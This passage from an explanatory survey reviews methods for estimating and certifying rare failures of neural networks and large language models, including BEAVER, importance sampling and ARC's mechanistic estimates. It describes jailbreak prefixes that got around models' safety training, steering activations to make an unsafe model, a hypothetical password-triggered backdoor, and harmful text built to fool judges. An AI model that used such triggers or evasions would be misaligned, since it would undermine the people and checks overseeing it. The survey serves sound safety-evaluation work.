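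*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) reduces this risk by using mixed-integer programming, an exact optimization technique, to find the most likely failures and then sampling around them. The method is guaranteed to be efficient as failures become ever rarer, but the exact search takes a lot of computation for large networks.

A trained controller may also fail too rarely for ordinary tests to reveal its failures. In 2019, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues used the failures of earlier, less reliable versions of a controller to learn which situations cause failure, then concentrated their tests of the final version on similar situations. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this cut the time needed to estimate failure rates from days to minutes or hours. The method works well only if the final version fails in situations similar to those in which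 earlier versions failed.

### What proofs can add

A sound method can rule out the hidden spikes that splitting might miss. It also reduces the number of tests, since only the part of the input region it leaves undecided needs sampling. The table shows how many tests are then needed to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 10^−9.

| Probability left undecided | Failure-free tests needed |
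|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 0.015 (Li and colleagues' narrowest ACAS Xu interval) | 46 million |
| 0.000001 | 3,000 |

Existing sound tools could therefore reduce the number of tests for some small networks by a factor of about 65. That would hardly matter for ACAS Xu, where a test takes almost no time, but it could help where each test is slow.

Rare failures can even make sound bounds easier to compute. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), every failure lies in a tiny triangle at the corner (1, 1) of the unit square. Cutting the square into quarters leaves only the top right one undecided, and the same happens each time the undecided quarter is cut again. After six rounds and 25 boxes, the undecided part has a probability of 0.00024, so the probability of failure is certain to be no higher than that. Random testing would need about 28,000 tests without a failure to show the same bound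 at 99.9% confidence, and would probably find a failure first.

Small probabilities are harder to show for real networks because loose output bounds can leave large parts of the input space undecided even when they contain no failures. On ACAS Xu network 3.3, PV's upper bound on the probability of violating Property 2 was still far above 10^−9 after a minute, whereas α,β-CROWN proved that the network never violates the property, which satisfies any limit. When the required probability is this small, a developer may do better to retrain the network or restrict its inputs until a yes-or-no proof succeeds than to bound the probability of the few failures that remain.

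## Whether any of this reaches large language models

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computed sound probability bounds for five such models. The largest has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16. This is surprising because sound probability bounds for ordinary networks exist only for small problems.

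Asking whether a language model can ever produce a forbidden reply is rarely informative, because the model normally gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the program discards unlikely tokens, every reply is possible and the answer is yes. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from experience with attacks that some prompt will always draw a biased answer from a model, so they believe certification has to be quantitative.

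### What is harder and what is easier

Bound propagation can cover all pixel changes of up to 0.01 with one box, but prompts are discrete and change by whole tokens. Adding "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A small region around a prompt is therefore not an obvious set of inputs to verify.

A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10^165 possible replies of 32 tokens, so a tool can't check them one by one.

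The property is also hard to write down. "Clear of conflict must not get the highest score" is a condition on five numbers, but nobody has a formula for "harmful". Researchers use a judge instead, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or another language model.

Linear bounds get looser as they pass through more layers. Chaudhary and colleagues expect existing verifiers to lose so much precision on a large language model that the results would be inconclusive.

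Language models are easier to verify than image classifiers in two respects, though. First, for a fixed prompt, the model supplies the probability distribution over replies, so nobody has to choose one. Second, the exact probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a tool that sorts replies into groups never has to measure the volume of a polytope, the step that forced BaB-prob to use sampling.

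### Exploring the tree of possible replies

BEAVER uses branch and bound, as PV does, but it splits the model's replies instead of its inputs. The possible replies form a tree whose root is the empty reply, and each branch adds a token. BEAVER starts at the root and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the most probable unsettled reply, whether finished or unfinished.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add each continuation to the list.
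3. If it is finished, ask the judge whether it breaks the property.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list files by writing a computer command. The judge forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or read the password file. After eight runs of the model, the tree looks like this:

- Finished replies that the judge has accepted have a total probability of 0.58.
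- One finished reply, which deletes a directory, breaks the rule and has a probability of 0.09.
- All the other branches together have a probability of 0.33.

The violation probability is at least 0.09. It is at most 0.42, because the unsettled branches would add only 0.33 even if they all ended in violations. The branch probabilities always add up to 1, so the error can't exceed the probability that remains unsettled. As with PV, a user can stop at any time.

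If later tokens can't undo a violation, the judge can check unfinished replies too. In the example, BEAVER could then reject every command that begins with a forbidden word, which would raise the lower bound to 0.17 and save three runs.

BEAVER stops when no unsettled branch has a probability above a tolerance the user sets. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each branch separately, and the probabilities of many unsettled branches can add up to much more than the tolerance. The file example had a tolerance of 0.08 and ended with a gap of 0.33.

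BEAVER was tested on prompts designed to elicit insecure code or toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the violation probability was certain to exceed 10%, and as safe if it was certain not to. The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
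| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a baseline that draws random replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. That baseline also produces sound bounds, but it uses samples poorly compared with an ordinary statistical test, which would count the failures. BEAVER processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, or about five seconds each. In five seconds, a graphics processor could probably generate 500 short replies from one of the smaller models, enough for a 95% confidence interval about nine percentage points wide, whereas BEAVER's bounds on toxic text were 20 to 40 points apart on average. BEAVER's advantages are that its bounds are certain and that anyone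 with the same weights can reproduce them.

These bounds are also far from showing that a failure is rare. At each step, BEAVER keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to 99% of the total probability or 500 tokens, and counts the remaining probability as unsettled. This is sensible when the threshold is 10%, but it makes a bound of one in a million practically unreachable.

Longer replies are harder to verify. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens there are 1,024 unfinished replies, each with a probability just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop after 1,023 runs without settling anything. Real models are usually more predictable than this, but Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space grows rapidly with reply length. They also count a reply as complete when it reaches the limit of 32 tokens, so violations after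 that point don't count.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the analysis sampled the reasoning and explored only the answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had a certified risk above 10% in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A safety check limited to the reasoning would miss these cases.

### Searching the tree for forbidden replies

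Expanding the most probable branch first is a slow way to find a rare failure, so Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prioritize branches that look harmful. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful replies to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The search favors unfinished replies that are fairly probable and whose activations point in this direction. Whenever the judge flags a reply, the search adds that reply's exact probability to a running total.

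The total is a sound lower bound even if the search is poor, because it counts only replies the model can actually give, and unexplored branches can only add to it. Poor guesses only loosen the bound, as with Li and colleagues' sample-guided cuts.

Nazeri and colleagues used a budget of 1,000 tokens to show that Llama 3.2 3B has at least a 4 in 10 million chance of using a forbidden word in reply to one request for the ingredients of an explosive. The same budget was enough to sample only about 70 ordinary replies. None contained a forbidden word, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. For Phi-4 and a milder version of the request, the lower bound was 2.3 × 10^−14. If the true probability were that low, a billion requests a day would produce about one such reply every 120 years.

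Wadhwa and colleagues point out in a later revision of their paper that a lower bound can prove a model unsafe but never safe. When they tried the method with BEAVER's budget, it also found fewer risky prompts. The gap between 4 in 10 million and 5.2% leaves much room for disagreement.

### Certifying a family of prompts

A developer may want a bound that covers many different prompts. Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, which also built BEAVER, has developed several tools for this. The researchers write a program that generates random prompts, run the model on a sample of them, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that remains valid for small samples. If 45 of 50 sampled prompts got acceptable answers, the 95% interval would run from 78% to 97%. The tester needs only the model's replies, so the method also works on closed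 models behind a paid interface.

LLMCert-B, which Chaudhary and colleagues first called QuaCer-B, tests for bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that are identical except for a demographic word, such as "woman" or "man". The tool puts a random prefix in front of all of them, and a bias detector compares the replies. The prefix may be:

- a random sequence of tokens;
- a mixture of known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training; or
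- a jailbreak whose internal representation has been slightly altered, which requires access to the model.

Prefixes based on jailbreaks easily got around the safety training of leading models. Larger models were not consistently fairer than smaller ones.

LLMCert-C, formerly QuaCer-C, tests whether a model can answer questions about a text it has just been given. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) build the prompts from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The model must name the item at the end of a randomly chosen chain of relations. The prompt includes a passage about each item along the chain, with the information shuffled, and a distractor about something related that isn't the answer. In a medical example, the chain starts from paracetamol overdose and the distractor is about vomiting. Larger models did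 better here, but shuffling and distractors lowered every model's performance. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), a later version of this work, describes the resulting rankings as the first with formal guarantees.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined this approach with BEAVER. They added a random system prompt to each request, pairing an invented persona with extra pressure, such as an instruction not to redact an email address. For each task, they drew 300 of these prompts and counted how many BEAVER certified as risky. For insecure code, BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 57% for the share of such prompts it would certify.

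Only the lower end of that interval is a bound on the true share of risky prompts. BEAVER left 120 of the 300 prompts undecided, and if all of those were risky, the share in the sample would be 92%. On the email-leakage task, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each model. On the toxic-text task, the lower bounds ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama.

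These percentages describe a distribution of attacks that researchers wrote, so they don't show how often an ordinary user will get insecure code. *Lumos* (2025), from the same group, provides a language for describing distributions, which makes it easier to try many of them. It also includes instructions that get a language model to turn a plain English description into a working certification program. That could save a lot of work, but someone would have to check that the program draws prompts that match the description.

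### Estimating replies too rare to sample

A harmful reply that occurs once in a million requests would appear about once a day in a service that receives a million such requests a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore expect behavior that developers never saw in testing to become prominent in use. Their paper, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapts methods from statistical physics to find such behavior, though its experiments measure the readability of children's stories written by a small model.

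Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. For each request, they first took the reply the model produces by always choosing the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
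|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a "harmful direction" to its activations, draw k replies from this version, and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

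(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(x) its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 20 of 100 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 20,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.2/20,000, or one in 100,000. In their tests, this matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

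In importance sampling, most runs miss any kind of failure that the substitute distribution makes unlikely. When a reply of that kind appears, its weight p/q is very large and the estimate jumps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this "under-coverage" and warns that it can make the estimator collapse even when harmful replies are common in the sample. Angell and colleagues reduce the risk by mixing the two models and by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

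Angell and colleagues' comparison can't show whether their smallest estimates, some as low as 5 × 10^−12, are right. The reference values come from 10,000 replies, so they are unreliable below about one in 1,000, and the smallest possible value above zero is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference value was zero.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using the unsafe version. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This resembles multilevel splitting, and it has the same weakness when nothing in an unfinished reply indicates that a failure is coming.

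### Rare prompts and what activations can tell

In these experiments the prompt is fixed and the reply is random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead draw prompts at random and always take the model's most likely next token. They estimate how often that is one particular token, focusing on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

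Their importance sampling methods search for prompts that produce the token. This can't work if such prompts are too hard to find, so Wu and Hilton also propose extrapolating from activations, the numbers inside the network. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), their main method of this kind, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before the output.
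2. Rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated.
3. Split each set of activations into a part that favors the target token and a remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and count how many combinations would produce the token.

With 10,000 prompts, this gives 100 million combinations, so QLD can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000 without finding a prompt that produces the target token. But it assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the target token appears only if the first part is large and the remainder is small, but in real prompts the two are always large together. The token never appears, yet QLD would estimate a positive probability because it would combine large first parts from some prompts with small remainders from others.

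Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimate wouldn't have. When Parulekar and Liu tested the methods without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the extrapolation method QLD tended to overestimate.

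Which method looks best also depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4, which suits a safety test. The correction is needed because an estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

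A new method also applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It beat QLD on models with one and four layers when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and roughly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. The new method needs a formula for the distribution of activations, and its estimates are only as good as that formula. All these models are tiny by current standards.

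### Deriving an estimate from the network's structure

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. ARC's researchers think neither sampling nor proof will be enough for the failures that worry them most. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular 20-character password. Random prompts will almost certainly not contain it, and a search has nothing to guide it. A formal proof about a model with billions of parameters is infeasible. But someone who could see from the weights that the model compares each prompt with a single stored password could estimate the probability of misbehavior as one divided by the number of possible passwords, without finding the password itself.

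In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked whether there is a general framework for estimates of this kind, which are reasoned from a system's structure but not proved. In 2025, Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured that such "mechanistic" estimates can match or beat any other method, including sampling.

One of the techniques from 2022, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of a distribution through a computation without sampling. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape, and the first two are the mean and the variance. In the two-input network, x1 + x2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. A Gaussian with these values gives a probability of 0.110 that the sum exceeds 1.5, while the true probability is 0.125. Correcting for the fourth cumulant (the third is zero) improves the estimate to 0.119.

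The same calculation poorly estimates the probability of the rare failure, because a few summary numbers describe the middle of a distribution much better than its tail. For the network with 1.99, the Gaussian estimate is 0.0077, about 150 times the true probability of 0.00005. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.0040, which is still about 80 times the true probability.

ARC's main result of 2026 concerns larger networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a sampling-free method can estimate the average loss of wide, fully connected networks much more efficiently than sampling. ARC hopes further work will reduce the compute needed to train networks against losses dominated by rare events.

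These networks are untrained and have random weights. The result does test the conjecture, but in an easy case, because random weights have no hidden structure and the assumption that many quantities are nearly independent holds well. Training creates the dependencies that this assumption ignores. QLD's overestimates show what can go wrong, since language models' activations contain extreme values that remain after rescaling. A mechanistic estimate also has no guaranteed margin of error, so a regulator would have to trust the reasoning behind it. The password example is still a good argument for the research, because no other method in this literature would work there.

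### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users will then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted behavior, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. The behavior does not have to occur during the test. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 10,000 has 10^−4. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows a hundredfold, so we would expect the worst of a million to have a probability of about 10^−2. Jones and colleagues report forecasts that held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested.

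Such a forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble future ones and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release and continuing to track the largest probability after launch. Tracking would reveal a change in the kind of prompts users send, though perhaps too late to prevent the first failures.

Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful reply they had written, because measuring each prompt's probability by sampling took too much computation. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut. A model can usually phrase a harmful answer in many ways, so the probability of one reply can be much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. Importance sampling can give a better estimate.

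With it, Angell and colleagues made their own forecasts. If a share F of test prompts has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F^n

To test this, they had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of these 7,725 prompts as the test and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest, the "future" prompts. This is much easier than forecasting a deployment. There were only 2.3 times as many future prompts as test prompts, and because the split was random, most of the future prompts were probably rewordings of requests that were also in the test.

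### When the judge is wrong, and what each number covers

Every method in this section that deals with harm depends on a judge. Let p be the true probability of a harmful reply, m the share of harmful replies that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The probability of a flagged reply is then

p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

When failures are rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the estimated failure rate. If one reply in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, nearly all the flagged replies are harmless and the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. Missing a tenth of the harmful replies would, on its own, lower the estimate by only a tenth. A sound bound doesn't correct these errors, because it bounds the rate of replies the judge flags rather than the rate of harmful replies.

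Some of the harmful replies that Angell and colleagues found among 10,000 could be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. But Olmo had at least one flagged reply to only 17.9% of requests. If the judge's error rate is about the same for all five models, it is therefore at most about one in 50,000, and the much higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models must be mostly real. Angell and colleagues name judge errors as a limitation but don't measure them.

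A search for flagged replies will also find the judge's mistakes. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, the request was for tools to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the judge was a list of three software names. One reply flagged as harmful warned against hacking and then named Scapy, a common package for analyzing network traffic. People can correct such errors with fairly little effort by reading the flagged replies. Missed failures are harder to find, especially if a model produces harmful text designed to look harmless.

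Even with a perfect judge, the numbers cover different things.

| Method | What varies | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues | The reply to one prompt, up to 32 tokens | Sound lower and upper bounds |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | The reply to one prompt, up to 128 tokens | Sound lower bound |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | The reply to one prompt | Estimate |
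| LLMCert-B, by Chaudhary and colleagues | Prompts from a written distribution | Statistical bounds |
| QLD, by Wu and Hilton | Prompts from a stated distribution, with a one-token output | Estimate |
| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | The prompts that users will send | Extrapolation |

The failure probability for one prompt can be a badly misleading guide to how often a deployed model will fail. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" about one time in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, which has the same meaning, the estimate was 19%. If a million people used the original wording and 1,000 used the rewording, we would expect about one harmful reply to the first group and 190 to the second.
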